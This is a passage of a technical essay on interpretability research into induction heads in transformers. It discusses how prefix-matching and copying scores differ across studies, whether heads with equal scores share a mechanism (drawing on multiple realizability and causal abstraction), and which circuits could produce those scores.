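A suppressing head like this could look very much like an induction head on repeated random tokens. Induction heads in earlier layers predict the next token, so the suppressing head would attend to that token's earlier appearance, which is the target in the prefix-matching test. Its prefix-matching score would be high even though it lowers that token's logit, which is the opposite of copying. It remains unknown whether the heads that Olsson and colleagues found in their models work this way.

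A copying score must be signed to distinguish a head that suppresses a token from one that has no preference. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a z-score. The researchers show the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. At each position in the second copy, they compare the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token that induction predicts with its contributions to the logits of 512 random tokens that are not in the sequence. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the first contribution exceeds the average of the others. A head with no preference scores 0, and a head that suppresses the predicted token scores below 0.

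### Whether the copying score is needed

Several researchers, including Crosbie and Shutova, use prefix matching alone because many less relevant heads also copy well. Much of the evidence for this view comes from OPT-66B.

Bansal and colleagues found that only a small group of heads in that 64-layer model had high prefix-matching scores, nearly all in layer 31 or above. More heads had high copying scores, most of them in layer 41 or above. The researchers then ranked all the heads by their importance for 14 language tasks and removed them in steps, starting with the least important. At each step they added up the scores of the remaining heads.

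When Bansal and colleagues removed the first 20% of heads, the total prefix-matching score hardly changed, and it fell sharply only after they had removed 40%. The total copying score fell quickly and steadily from the start. They concluded that even unimportant heads can copy to some extent. They still used both scores, and they counted a head as a plausible induction head only if it did both prefix matching and copying.

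In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) drew the stronger conclusion from the steady fall that copying is spread across nearly all heads. They argued that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head.

Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of task importance, but Doan and colleagues' argument depends on misreading this as order of copying score, from lowest to highest. If the weakest copiers had been removed first, a steep early fall would show that even they contribute a lot. With heads removed in order of importance, a steady fall shows only that copying has little to do with importance. If one head in ten did all the copying and these heads were scattered evenly through the ranking, removing any 10% stretch of the ranking would still remove about 10% of the total.

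Heads that don't copy also inflate the total. The OPT-66B score can't go below zero, so a head with no preference gets a small positive score by chance. This works out to about 0.04 for the shortest test sequences (100 tokens) and 0.007 for the longest (892 tokens). Added up over thousands of heads, these chance scores would by themselves make the total fall steadily as sequences get longer.

Bansal and colleagues found more heads with high copying scores than with high prefix-matching scores, so the copying score alone would be a poor way to find induction heads. It can still be useful as a second condition because, even if hundreds of heads copy, some heads that match prefixes may not. Anti-copying heads are an example.

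Doan and colleagues also have experimental support for the heads they chose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to sort strings into those that follow a pattern, such as "XHXH", and those that don't. When they ablated three or more of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, recall on the patterned strings fell by about 75%. The heads clearly matter, but the researchers also noticed that the ablated model's output was broken, so some of the drop may reflect general damage.

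The same study describes the prefix-matching score first as attention to the token that comes next, and later as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. The original copying score would not expose a head that attends to the earlier occurrence, since the head may copy whatever it attends to. The z-score would expose it, because after the second "oak" the head promotes "oak" again, although the next token is "tin".

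#### Evidence from training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found an advantage in measuring a head's output as well as its attention. They used influence functions to find which training examples cause an induction head to form in Pythia, a family of small open models. Influence functions estimate how much each training example raised or lowered a chosen quantity, in this case the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token that induction predicts, measured on repeated random tokens.

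For the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they scored about a million training examples and selected the top 100,000. Many of the top-ranked examples in their experiments were highly repetitive, such as stretches of XML or LaTeX code. Adding extra copies of the selected examples during training made the head form sooner, and leaving them out made it form later. Making the same changes with random examples had no such effect.

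Chen and colleagues then replaced the logit measure with a prefix-matching score, and the examples they selected with it had a weaker effect. They concluded that prefix matching alone doesn't capture what an induction head does. Part of the reason is that a head's attention weights don't depend on its own $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices, so a measure based on attention can't detect examples that train the head through those matrices.

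This result is about finding training data, and a measure that is worse at that task could still be good enough for identifying induction heads. Another experiment in the same study favours prefix matching. Chen and colleagues gave the 14-million-parameter model a random pattern A B C, some filler, and then A B again, and measured how much the logit of C dropped when they ablated the head. The size of this drop and the head's prefix-matching score increased during the same period of training, and both responded in the same way to changes in the training data.

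They take this as strong evidence that the prefix-matching score is a reliable proxy. It is good evidence for the head they tested, but they chose that head because it was the strongest induction head in a model with only 24 heads. The proxy could work well for tracking one such head through training, but researchers who use it to sort the 1,024 heads of a larger model could still mistake heads that don't copy for induction heads.

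#### What a second criterion removes

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* sets the threshold for each score at the 95th percentile, so about 51 of the model's 1,024 heads exceed each one. Seven heads exceed both, compared with the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated. The scores are therefore related, but the copying requirement still excludes about 44 of the 51 heads that pass the prefix-matching test.

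Because a percentile is a relative cutoff, some of the 44 heads in the top 5% for prefix matching but not for copying may match prefixes only weakly. Others may still copy to a useful degree. The study mainly used the test to check whether the ten heads that carry the user's opinion are typical induction heads. None of the ten has a high score on either measure, so prefix matching alone would have ruled them out.

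The four studies that measure copying use the word for somewhat different things:

| Study | Random input | Token whose logit counts | Compared with | Score with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, once | the attended token | all tokens in the sample | about −0.85 (reconstructed) |
| Bansal and colleagues | 100 to 892 tokens, once | the most attended token | tokens up to that position | about 0.01 to 0.04 |
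| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | 50 tokens, twice | the token that induction predicts | 512 random tokens | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | a repeated random block | the token that induction predicts | nothing | no fixed value |

Much of the disagreement over the copying score comes from this difference. A head that copies whatever it attends to can do well on either of the first two measures, which is why so many heads seem to copy. On the z-score, the same head would get close to zero unless it also attended to the right token. The objection that irrelevant heads copy well therefore applies to tests on an unrepeated sequence, and has much less force when researchers measure copying at the matched position.

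## What it means for two heads to share a mechanism

Two attention heads can be alike in their signature, their algorithm or their circuit. The prefix-matching and copying scores measure only the signature, which is a head's pattern of attention and direct output on repeated random tokens.

| Heads alike in | What they have in common | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| signature | on repeated random tokens, both attend to the token that induction predicts and raise its logit | whether they match tokens at all |
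| algorithm | both find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it | which components make the match possible |
| circuit | the same kinds of earlier components supply the match, by the same route | layers, exact weights and strength |

Two heads can share a signature without running the same algorithm. For example, a head that attends a fixed distance back can have the right attention pattern without comparing any tokens. Even heads that run the same algorithm may use different circuits, because "find the earlier occurrence" doesn't specify how the head finds it. The two-layer toy model uses previous-token tags, which are one way to do this.

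Two heads can have the same prefix-matching score even if they compute their attention patterns differently. The score is based on the attention pattern, which is internal to the model but is only the result of the head's matching computation. The dot product that determines a head's attention is a sum of contributions from different earlier components, and different contributions can add up to the same total. Suppose one head's target gets an attention score of 5, all of it from a previous-token head's tag, while another head's target gets 2 from such a tag and 3 from an MLP. If the 75 other positions have attention scores of zero, both heads give the target a weight of 0.66, so their attention patterns and prefix-matching scores are the same.

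### Two definitions under one name

Alexandre Variengien, an interpretability researcher, distinguishes two definitions of an induction head. Anthropic's 2021 paper defines it by its mechanism, the two-head circuit, and Anthropic's 2022 paper defines it by its behaviour, as measured by the two scores. A head with the 2021 mechanism also meets the behavioural definition, but a head could meet that definition through a different mechanism.

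Variengien complains that many texts switch from one definition to the other. They introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit, then say the heads matter because they may account for most in-context learning. The circuit comes from the toy model, while the evidence about in-context learning in large models concerns heads that researchers selected by score. Connecting the two claims requires assuming that the high-scoring heads contain the circuit. Many people Variengien talked to wrongly believed that researchers had already worked out the mechanism in large models.

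He also concedes that he sharpened the contrast, since neither paper claims this. Neel Nanda, who worked on the 2021 paper, avoids the problem by using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for any head that shows the behaviour.

Even the mechanistic definition allows some differences between heads. Variengien notes that nobody knows what the toy model's heads do with the many paths outside the two-head circuit. Two heads could therefore share that circuit and differ in everything else that contributes to their attention.

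### Multiple realization

Philosophers have long argued about whether things that do the same job must do it in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the debate to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 against the view that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems are so different that they are unlikely to share a single physical state whenever they are in pain. If several physical kinds can realize pain, pain can't be identical to any one of them.

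Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. If pain is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, a law connecting pain to physics would have a long list of alternative states on its physical side. Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to be a kind that appears in any physical law. Generalisations about pain would then belong to psychology and have no counterpart in physics.

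The behavioural definition makes "induction head" a functional kind, like "mousetrap", an example used by Ned Block and Fodor. Anything that catches mice in the right way counts as a mousetrap, so you can't tell from the word alone whether it has a spring inside. Some philosophers went further and suggested that a mental state might have different realizations within a single person's brain. The counterpart here would be two heads in the same model that get the same scores by different means.

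#### The objection about grain

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that apparent cases of multiple realization often depend on comparing function and mechanism at different levels of detail, or grains. Philosophers count hunger in a human and hunger in an octopus as the same mental state by ignoring what each animal eats and how it looks for food. But they count the two brains as different because of details no bigger than the ones they ignored. If they used the same grain for both comparisons, the mental states and the brain states would both count as the same at a coarse grain and as different at a fine one.

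Neuroscientists treat brains as comparable across species. Bechtel and Mundale cite Korbinian Brodmann, who drew on 55 species for his map of the cortex in the early twentieth century and gave corresponding areas the same numbers in each species.

The same mismatch is easy to produce with attention heads. The signature is very coarse, just two averages over random text. If a researcher then describes each head's mechanism as a full list of paths and weights, almost any two heads that pass the tests will seem to do the same thing by different mechanisms. The opposite mistake is to describe the mechanism as coarsely as the signature, as "whatever makes the head match and copy", so that any two heads that match and copy share a mechanism by definition.

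Bechtel and Mundale add that asking whether two things are the same makes little sense without saying in what respect. How finely to compare heads depends on what a researcher wants to do. Someone who plans to stop a model from copying by removing the high-scoring heads may need to know only their signatures, but someone who plans to remove a previous-token head instead needs to know whether all the high-scoring heads depend on it.

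It isn't obvious, though, how to match the grain of a behavioural description to that of a mechanistic one. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision form a series from coarse to fine, but doubts that there is a similar series for the brain. Attention heads raise the same difficulty, because there is no common scale for comparing how fine the descriptions "scores 0.9 for prefix matching" and "reads its keys from a previous-token head" are.

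#### Which differences count

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro try to say which differences matter. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), published on the Blog of the APA, they set four conditions for two things to be different realizations of one kind:

- One way of classifying things puts them in the same kind.
- Another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds.
- The features that set them apart in the second classification are among those that make them alike in the first.
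- The difference is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

A digital watch and an analogue watch meet these conditions because both keep time but use different parts to do it. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length do not, because that difference doesn't affect how they keep time.

For attention heads, the two scores can serve as the first classification and circuit analysis as the second. The third condition excludes differences unrelated to matching or copying on the test, such as how two heads respond to punctuation. The fourth should exclude cases where two heads differ only in the layer of their previous-token heads, such as layer 2 for one and layer 5 for the other. A head that found its target by pointer arithmetic, using positions instead of the token identities that the toy model's heads use, would be a good candidate for a different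 realization.

Shapiro had earlier posed a dilemma for anyone who claims multiple realization. If two devices work in the same way in every respect that matters to their function, they aren't different realizations. If they work in very different ways, few generalizations will be true of both except "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. The philosopher Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro assumed a contested account of realization.

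The dilemma still shows why it matters whether we call two heads by the same name. The generalisation that induction heads continue repeated random sequences is uninformative, because it only restates the test. More useful generalisations would predict what else the heads do, or what happens to them when a researcher removes some other component. These are the most likely to fail if the heads work in different ways.

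Differences in mechanism also give researchers a reason to look for differences in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mark Couch's example of octopus and primate eyes, which do similar jobs with different parts. They have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Two heads with equal scores on random tokens could likewise behave differently on other text.

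The mechanism still matters when several mechanisms can do the same job. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare studying the mind to working out the rules of chess by watching people play. A pawn can be a piece of plastic or a coconut, so its material isn't what makes it a pawn. But an observer who doesn't know the rules can still learn something from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike. Similarly, the weights of one induction head can help researchers work out what such heads compute, even if other heads use different weights and another route to reach the same result.

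### What a mechanistic explanation includes

*Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* describes a mechanistic explanation as one that refers to a mechanism's components, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. This account draws on the philosopher Carl Craver, who argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that many useful models don't explain anything. Some summarise data, some are sketches that use filler terms in place of missing details, and some describe how something could work without showing that it works that way.

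Craver's main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical signal that travels along a nerve cell. He uses the model's later history to show how researchers turned a sketch into an explanation by discovering the details of the mechanism.

By these standards the two scores are a data summary. "The head matches the prefix and copies the next token" is a sketch, because "matches" is a filler term that doesn't specify which components supply the information or how it reaches the head. The two-head circuit supplies those details. In the toy model, the weights support it, at least in part, as an account of how the heads actually work. For a head in a model with forty layers and MLPs, it is only an account of how the head could work until someone checks whether the head works that way.

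Some philosophers think an explanation can have less detail than this. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) argues that models of abilities such as object recognition can explain them without describing a mechanism. On that view, "match and copy" might be a good explanation of why a language model predicts "sat" after the second "cat". But a researcher couldn't use it to determine whether another head that matches and copies has the same circuit.

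### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal way to say that a complicated system carries out a simpler algorithm. It describes both as sets of variables, each of which depends on the input and on earlier variables. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that the algorithm abstracts the system if there is a map from the system's variables onto the algorithm's that preserves the causal relations. In practice, changing a part of the network should have the effect that the algorithm predicts for a change to the corresponding variable.

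An algorithm for induction might have two variables. $M$ is the position right after the earlier occurrence of the current token, and $O$ is the token at that position. In "cat sat down . cat", with a start marker at position 1, $M$ is 3 and $O$ is "sat". A researcher could map $M$ to the head's attention pattern and $O$ to the token that the head promotes, then force the head to attend to position 4. Under the algorithm, the head should now promote "down". If it does, the result supports this part of the mapping.

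Such an experiment would give the same result for any head that copies, regardless of how the head normally finds its target, because the researcher has set $M$ by hand. Testing the circuit requires adding a variable to the algorithm for the tags that record which token came before each position. The researcher could swap the tags at positions 3 and 4, so that "down" has the tag "preceded by cat". A head that matches against these tags should move its attention to "down", while a head that finds its target in some other way should not. Two heads can therefore share a two-variable abstraction but differ under a three-variable one.

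An abstraction is too easy to find unless its level of detail is restricted. Any network is trivially an abstraction of itself. At the other extreme, an "algorithm" with a single variable that turns the whole input into the whole output fits every network with the same behaviour. The map must also be restricted, because if every possible map is allowed, any circuit with the right outputs counts as an implementation of the algorithm under mild assumptions, according to a result by Sutter and colleagues that Sun and Toneva cite.

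Sensible restrictions don't guarantee a unique answer either. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations that fitted one circuit, and different algorithms that could be causally aligned with the same network. So even if "match and copy" fits two heads, some other description could fit only one of them.

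### Comparing sets of implementations

One algorithm can have many circuits and one circuit can have many interpretations, so Sun and Toneva propose comparing interpretations by their whole sets of implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They define the distance between two interpretations as the distance between their sets of implementations, so a small distance means that every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

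Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence by sampling. They make variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for a task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of representations into the other. After $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, they count the number of times $s$ that the model's own variant was at least as close, and compute

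$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two models are indistinguishable, each model's own variant should be closer about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and congruity is about 1. If each model's own variant is always closer, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between those that sort and those that count. This fits the idea that the four sorting algorithms are the same at a coarse level of description but differ in their details.

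Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families had higher congruity than expected, and they don't know why.

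The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it does require knowing which components are outside the circuit. It also compares whole models on a task. To use it on two induction heads, researchers would first have to find the earlier components that each head depends on, which would already tell them much of what they wanted to find out.

One of Sun and Toneva's theorems suggests another difficulty. Leaving out several error terms, it limits the distance between two interpretations to

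$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}}$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ measures how different the two models' representations are and each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. For a vague interpretation with very different implementations, $\kappa$ is large and the limit says little, even when the representations are similar. "Match and copy" may well be such an interpretation.

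### How grain changed the answer for modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 11 = 8. Researchers have trained many small networks on it and have changed their view more than once about whether these networks share a mechanism.

The networks place each number $a$ on a circle, at the point

$$E_a = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi f a}{n},\; \sin\frac{2\pi f a}{n}\right)$$

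where $n$ is the modulus and $f$ is a frequency that the network learns. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported two different circuits for the next step. A "clock" circuit adds the angles of the two inputs, and a "pizza" circuit adds the points themselves, $E_a + E_b$. The table works this out for three sums with the same answer, with $n = 12$ and $f = 1$.

| Sum | Answer | Clock: angle | Pizza: angle | Pizza: distance from the centre |
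|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 240° | 120° | 1.73 |
| 2 + 6 | 8 | 240° | 120° | 1.00 |
| 9 + 11 | 8 | 240° | 300° | 1.73 |

The clock circuit sends all three sums to the same point on the circle. The pizza circuit spreads them along a line through the centre, at distances that depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Later layers therefore have to compute the answer differently for each circuit.

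*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock and pizza circuits as very different implementations of one abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of a standard search algorithm, one written with a linked list and the other with a queue. The shared algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and groups at several frequencies overlap at the right answer.

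Later in 2025, some of the same researchers disputed the difference between the clock and pizza networks. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons in each network by frequency and studied the inputs to each group, including in two of Zhong and colleagues' networks. The supposed clock network formed the same flat disc as the pizza network, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Its activity also depended on the distance between the inputs, which was supposed to distinguish pizza circuits. They concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

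They did find a different shape in networks that receive the two inputs side by side instead of added together. These networks form a torus, the surface of a ring, with the variance spread evenly over four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the disc and the torus in the same family because the disc is a projection of the torus. A researcher interested in the exact representation would still count the two shapes as different.

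McCracken and colleagues changed the answer by comparing the two circuits at a coarser level of detail, though the circuits themselves were as different as before. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues changed it by measuring the networks again and finding that one of the circuits wasn't there. Anyone claiming that two induction heads share a mechanism needs to specify the level of detail as well as the evidence, because a change in either could change the conclusion.

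### From two passing scores to one mechanism

The inference from scores to a shared mechanism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both heads pass the prefix-matching and copying tests.
2. Passing the tests requires matching the prefix and copying the next token.
3. Heads that match and copy do so by the same means.
4. Therefore, the two heads share a mechanism.

The argument depends on what "the same means" covers. If it covers only the algorithm, premise 3 is true by definition, and the conclusion adds nothing to the first two premises. If it covers the circuit, premise 3 is a substantial claim about how transformers work, and the scores provide no direct evidence for it. The argument fails if a reader accepts premise 3 as a claim about the algorithm and then takes the conclusion as a claim about the circuit.

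The scores are the evidence for premise 1, provided that researchers used the same version of each test and the same cutoffs for both heads. Researchers can test premise 2 by changing the distance between repeats and measuring copying at the matched position. A head that passes all these versions without comparing tokens would be a counterexample.

Premise 3 needs evidence from outside the tests. The premise is true of every passing head if transformers can match prefixes in only one way, so it matters which other circuits are possible and whether training produces them. For particular heads, researchers can look for the prefix-matching mechanism in the weights, or remove a previous-token head and see whether the later head still finds its target. Some argue that what holds in small models probably holds in large ones too. Behaviour on ordinary text is also relevant, especially if some heads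 normally do something else and use induction only when the text is random.

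## Which circuits can produce a passing score

Transformers can match prefixes in at least two basic ways, each with variants, and all of them can produce the same scores.

### What information has to move

If researchers run the prefix-matching test with random tokens and several repeat lengths, no head can pass by attending a fixed distance back. In the scoring example, the sequence "fig oak tin jam rug" appears twice. When the model reaches the second "oak", at position 7, a passing head must attend to "tin" at position 3.

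The attention score for this pair depends only on the residual stream at the two positions. Before any layer has run, the stream holds "oak" at position 7 and "tin" at position 3. In some models it also holds the position numbers. The tokens are random and the spacing varies, so neither the tokens nor the position numbers link the two positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) says the task takes two layers because the two positions have no information in common at first.

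An earlier layer can supply the link in two ways. It can copy the identity of the first "oak" from position 2 to position 3, where the induction head uses it in the key. Or it can copy the location of the first "oak" to position 7, where the induction head uses it in the query.

A model could also store the pair "oak, tin" at a later position, such as position 4, and have a head fetch "tin" from there. That head would carry out induction and promote the right token, but it would score zero for prefix matching because the test counts only attention to position 3.

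### Why one layer is not enough

An ordinary one-layer model has no earlier layer to add information about the preceding token to each position. Its heads, whatever their width, can score little better on the test than they would by attending at the typical distance between repeats.

Several heads that all fail the test might still produce the right prediction together. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this becomes expensive as sequences get longer. In their version of the task, the correct output at each position is the token that came after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. If a one-layer transformer solves the task for sequences of length $n$, then

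$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the embedding dimension and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. The notation $\Omega(n)$ means that the product grows at least in proportion to $n$.

Most of the assumptions favor the model. The queries, keys and values can be any functions of the token and its position, while in a real head they are linear. The step from the residual stream to the output can also be any function, so adding an MLP after the attention layer would not help. The result holds even with only three different tokens. But the theorem assumes limited precision, meaning that rounding the model's internal values to $p$ bits doesn't change its output. It also assumes the model is right on every sequence, so it doesn't cover a model that is right only most of the time.

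#### The proof

The proof uses a puzzle about communication. Alice has a list of $k$ bits and Bob has a number from 1 to $k$. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob then has to name the bit at that position in her list. Alice doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long.

Suppose Alice's bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and Bob's number is 3. They build a sequence in which Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except that he puts a question mark just before the third bit and another at the end:

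0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?

The last symbol is a question mark, and the symbol after the earlier question mark is Alice's third bit. A model that solves the induction task therefore outputs 1, the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can work out her share of this average without knowing Bob's number, because the keys and values for her bits don't depend on the symbols next to them. For each head, she sends Bob the average over her own positions, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds his share and runs the rest of the model to get the answer. The message takes $C \cdot hmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and it has to be at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits long, so

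$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

With a second layer, Alice can no longer do this, because by the time that layer runs, the stream at each of her positions may contain the symbol that Bob put before that position.

Sanford and colleagues note that two-layer models can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension if there are at most $n$ different tokens, and that the precision only has to grow with $\log n$. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) gives an explicit construction with one head in each layer.

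#### What the bound leaves open

The bound describes how $hmp$ must grow with context length, but it doesn't show that a one-layer model of ordinary size must fail. The one-layer model that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads, a 768-dimensional residual stream and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16 bits of precision, its $hmp$ would be about 147,000. This is well above the bound for that length, which is less than 4,100 because $C$ is greater than 1.

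*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type trade off the number of heads against dimension and precision, so they can't show that a given number of heads is too few at every width and precision.

In practice, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models, and *Birth of a Transformer* reports difficulty training one-layer models on a similar task that two-layer models could learn. The simpler argument about single heads matters more for the scores than the theorem does. Even a one-layer model large enough to solve the task would have no head that passes the strict prefix-matching test, unless its architecture shifted the keys by one position, as smeared keys do.

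### Previous-token tags

The toy model's circuit copies the token identity. A previous-token head writes "preceded by oak" at position 3, and the induction head's query for "oak" matches this tag.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* describes this K-composition circuit as two matching steps. The first head matches by position, attending to the previous token and copying its identity to the current position. The second head matches by token identity. The other basic route matches by token identity first and then by position.

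K-composition is the best documented route. Elhage and colleagues found it in the weights of their toy model, and some researchers have also studied it in GPT-2 small, whose heads are labeled by layer and number, counting from zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that head 5.5 has one of the five highest prefix-matching scores in GPT-2 small, and that 4.11 is one of the model's two strongest previous-token heads. *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how layers in language models communicate, uses the link from 4.11 to 5.5 as an example of key composition.

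### Pointer arithmetic

In the second route, an earlier head copies a position. At position 7, this head attends to the first "oak", at position 2, and copies that token's position embedding. The induction head shifts the embedding forward by one and uses the result, which represents position 3, as its query. The key at position 3 only has to contain its own position to match. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output goes into the query.

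A single fixed matrix can do the shift for every position if the embeddings have the right form. Suppose the model represents position $t$ as a point on a circle, $p_t = (\cos \omega t, \sin \omega t)$. A rotation $R$ through the angle $\omega$ turns $p_t$ into $p_{t+1}$ whatever $t$ is. The attention score for position $j$ is then

$$(R\,p_2) \cdot p_j = \cos\big(\omega (j - 3)\big)$$

which is highest at $j = 3$.

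The peak isn't very sharp. If $\omega$ is 30°, the score is 1 at position 3 and 0.87 at positions 2 and 4. Multiplying all the scores by 20 would give position 3 about 15 times the weight of either neighbour. Position 15 would also fall on the same point of the circle as position 3, so a model with long contexts would need circles with several frequencies.

Olsson and colleagues reported this "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in one short paragraph. They wrote that they had seen evidence of it in GPT-2, but they didn't describe the evidence or name any heads. Their own models can't use it, because position information never enters the residual stream. So a head in GPT-2 and a head in one of their models could have identical scores even though only the GPT-2 head could use this mechanism.

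Later evidence partly supports pointer arithmetic. The post *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* describes three first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that attend almost entirely to tokens identical to the current one. In one of them, head 0.1, attention to these copies falls off exponentially with distance. Heads like these could find the earlier "oak", which is the first half of pointer arithmetic.

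Duplicate-token heads can have other uses, though. Redwood Research studied a two-layer model that, like Anthropic's, keeps position information out of the residual stream. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that this model still has first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, so these heads can't be copying positions. Attending to another "oak" gives them the same output as attending to the current one. They therefore add a transformed version of the current token to the stream, and the induction heads use it in their queries. To confirm pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, researchers would also need to show that an induction head reads a copied position and shifts it by one.

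*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* makes the Q-composition route sound better established than it is. It describes both K-composition and Q-composition as mechanisms that earlier researchers found in two-layer attention-only models, but Olsson and colleagues reported the Q-composition mechanism, pointer arithmetic, only in GPT-2, which is deeper and has MLPs. The paper also shows mathematically that a psychological model of memory can be rewritten as a Q-composition head, but this isn't evidence that any trained language model has such a head.

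GPT-2 small may use both kinds of circuit for the same function. Head 5.5 could depend on tags from head 4.11 while another passing head uses pointers.

### Matching more than one token

A head can also match several tokens at once. This makes a difference when the current token has occurred more than once with different continuations, as in

fig oak tin jam oak rug fig oak

Before the last "oak", the word appears twice, once followed by "tin" and once by "rug". Matching only "oak" does not favor either one, but a head that matches "fig oak" attends to "tin".

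The longer match needs earlier heads to contribute to both the key and the query. The key at "tin" has to include the two tokens before it, "fig" and "oak", and the query at the last "oak" has to include the "fig" before it. Suppose a match on the nearest token adds 5 to the attention score and a match on the token before it adds 3. Then "tin" gets 8 and "rug" gets 5, and after the softmax "tin" has about 20 times the weight of "rug".

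The standard test can barely distinguish a head that matches one token from a head that requires two consecutive matching tokens. When all the tokens in the repeated sequence are distinct, every token in the second copy except the first has a matching token before it. A head that required two matches would therefore miss only the first query in the second copy. With 50 tokens shown twice, it would score 48/49, or 0.98.

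Some evidence suggests that real heads use more than one token. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, tested heads on tokens that had different successors in different contexts. Most of the induction heads attended more to the successor from the matching context. One head attended to both contexts equally for the first three repetitions and only then began to attend more to the matching one. A fixed two-token match would favour the matching context after one earlier example, so this head may be doing something more complicated. Saanum suggests an adaptive learning mechanism.

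*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) defines a $k$-th order induction head as one that matches the last $k$ tokens. It proves, under a technical assumption, that an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer can't represent such a head for $k$ of 4 or more, even with a vocabulary of only two tokens. So a head that matches long prefixes in a large model probably relies on a more elaborate circuit than the toy model's.

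### Several previous-token heads

One induction head can also read tags from several previous-token heads. If two of them both attend fully to the token before, their contributions to the attention score add up:

$$s = e_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K \left( W_{OV}^{(1)} + W_{OV}^{(2)} \right) e_b = s_1 + s_2$$

This is the toy model's matching formula with a second previous-token head's matrix added to the first.

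This makes experiments that remove one head at a time hard to interpret, because the softmax turns a sum of scores into attention weights nonlinearly. The table shows the weight on the target when 75 other positions have attention scores of zero.

| Contributions $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Both heads intact | First head removed | Second head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
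| 8 and 8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first two arrangements have identical scores until a researcher removes part of the circuit. In the third, removing either head alone has almost no effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the induction head doesn't depend on previous-token heads. Removing both would reduce the weight to 0.01.

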